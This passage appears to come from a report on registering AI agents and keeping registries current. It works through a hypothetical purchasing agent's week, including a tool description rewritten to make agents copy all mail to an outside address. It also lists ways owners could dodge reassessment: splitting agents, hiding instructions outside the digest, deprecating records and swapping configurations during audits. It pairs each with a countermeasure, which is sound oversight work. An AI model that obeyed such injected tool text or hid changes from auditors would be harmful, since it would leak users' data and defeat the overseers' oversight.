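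The record fields in AWS's *SDK for PHP V3* include name, description, version, type and a technical description of the resource. No field is specifically for the model, data stores or permissions, so a customer would have to put these in a custom record. The launch post lists entries for models, prompts and knowledge bases as future work, along with graphs of how resources depend on one another.

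Approval in AWS's registry controls whether people and agents can find a record by searching. Withdrawing approval doesn't by itself stop an agent that already uses the tool, though AWS plans to connect approvals to what agents can call. Without a map of dependencies, an administrator may not know which agents a withdrawal affects. AWS's *AGENTOPS04-BP01 Implement tool registry and catalog management* warns against retiring tools without telling the agents' owners, and against letting a registry no longer match what is available.

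### One week of the purchasing agent

Suppose the purchasing agent has the declared range above, and the following happens in one week.

- On Monday the company attaches an eleventh tool server, which reads delivery times from couriers.
- On Tuesday the mail server's operator rewrites the description of "send message" to tell agents to copy every message to an outside address.
- On Wednesday the company adds a fifth store, containing employees' home addresses, so that the agent can send chairs to people who work at home.
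- On Thursday the company moves the agent to a new model version that has passed its purchasing test.
- On Friday morning the agent gains the right to pay from the facilities budget as well as the office budget.
- On Friday afternoon it starts 200 sub-agents to ask for prices, with never more than 20 running at once.

The table shows which events would require a new or revised entry, assuming that the company learns of every change, the model register lists each version separately, and the permissions entry names each tool.

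| Unit or rule | New server | Rewritten description | New store | New model | New payment right | Sub-agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | No | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Purpose, with the EU's test for changes | Maybe | Maybe | Maybe | Maybe | Maybe | No |
| Permissions | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Running instance | No | No | No | No | No | 200 entries |
| Responsible party | No | No | No | No | No | No |
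| Configuration, strict rule | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Up to 200 entries |
| Declared range | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Linked entries | New entry and link | Revised entry | New entry and link | New entry and link | Revised link | No |

The "maybe" answers depend on whether the company foresaw the change and whether the change affects compliance. The strict rule could require 200 entries on Friday because each sub-agent's prompt names a different supplier and so has a different digest. If the company hashed a template with the supplier's name left blank, all 200 sub-agents would share one digest.

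The rewritten description, the store of home addresses and the new payment right change the risks most. Only the declared range requires a new entry for exactly these three, partly because its author thought of descriptions, personal data and budgets beforehand. If the range had been "any tool on the mail server", Tuesday's change would not have required a new entry.

Linked entries record every change to an agent's parts but don't show which changes require reassessing the agent. A company can combine the two approaches by putting the range in the agent's entry. When somebody revises the mail server's entry, software follows the links to every agent that uses the server and compares the change with each agent's range. The purchasing agent then needs a review, but an agent that only reads mail may not.

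The commercial registries would record fewer of these changes automatically. If the agent ran on a supported service and outside companies owned its tool servers, neither registry would show Tuesday's rewritten description until somebody updated the tool list. Google's registry could show the new payment right in the scope of a binding, but only if the company controlled that right through the credentials and kept the binding up to date. Thursday's new model would not change the record's version number in AWS's registry. Both registries list deployed programs, so they would probably have no entries for the 200 sub-agents.

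### Splitting and hiding changes

An owner who wants to avoid a new assessment can divide one agent into several. Ten purchasing agents, each limited to $5,000 a day, can together spend $50,000 a day while each stays within its range. Splitting also gives an unfit agent more chances to pass. If it has a 2.5% chance of passing one test and the owner submits it as 40 separate agents, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.975⁴⁰, or about 64%.

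deVadoss's answer is to give each firm one allowance for testing errors, which it can divide among its agents as it likes. A spending limit could work the same way. Whoever enforces the limit must then know which agents belong to the same firm, so the entries for the agents have to lead to an entry for the responsible party. A firm that registers its agents through several subsidiaries could still get around this unless the register also records who owns them.

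Changes are easy to hide in places the digest doesn't cover. For example, the prompt could tell the agent to follow the instructions in a particular document. If the digest includes only the document's address, the owner can rewrite the instructions without changing the digest. Similarly, the operator of a tool server that passes requests on to other servers can connect a new one behind it without changing the digest. The program that Dutta and Moharir used to compare entries would miss both changes because it compares only declared fields.

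To make hiding harder, deVadoss suggests that the platform running the agent, not its owner, should check the configuration against the digest. The platform can refuse to run an undeclared model or tool, but it can't detect a problem that nobody thought to declare. A company that runs agents on its own computers has no outside platform to run this check. The proposal also gives large cloud companies considerable power, and deVadoss leaves open who would supervise them.

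An owner can also interfere with automatic detection. In AWS's registry, an administrator who marks a detected record as deprecated stops all further updates to it, even if the agent keeps changing. Moving the agent to a service that the registry doesn't search, or to a region where the company hasn't switched on detection, also keeps later changes out of the registry. These features have ordinary uses, so an overseer should ask for an explanation before assuming bad faith.

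A dishonest owner might use the approved configuration during an audit and another one the rest of the time. Sealed audits make this risky, because the owner doesn't know which tasks the auditor has picked. These audits fail if the owner controls how the tasks are judged, so deVadoss requires independent judges. An auditor can also compare the agent's log with records that the owner can't edit. If the bank lists a payment from the facilities budget on a day when the log shows none, either the log is incomplete or something outside the registered agent made the payment.
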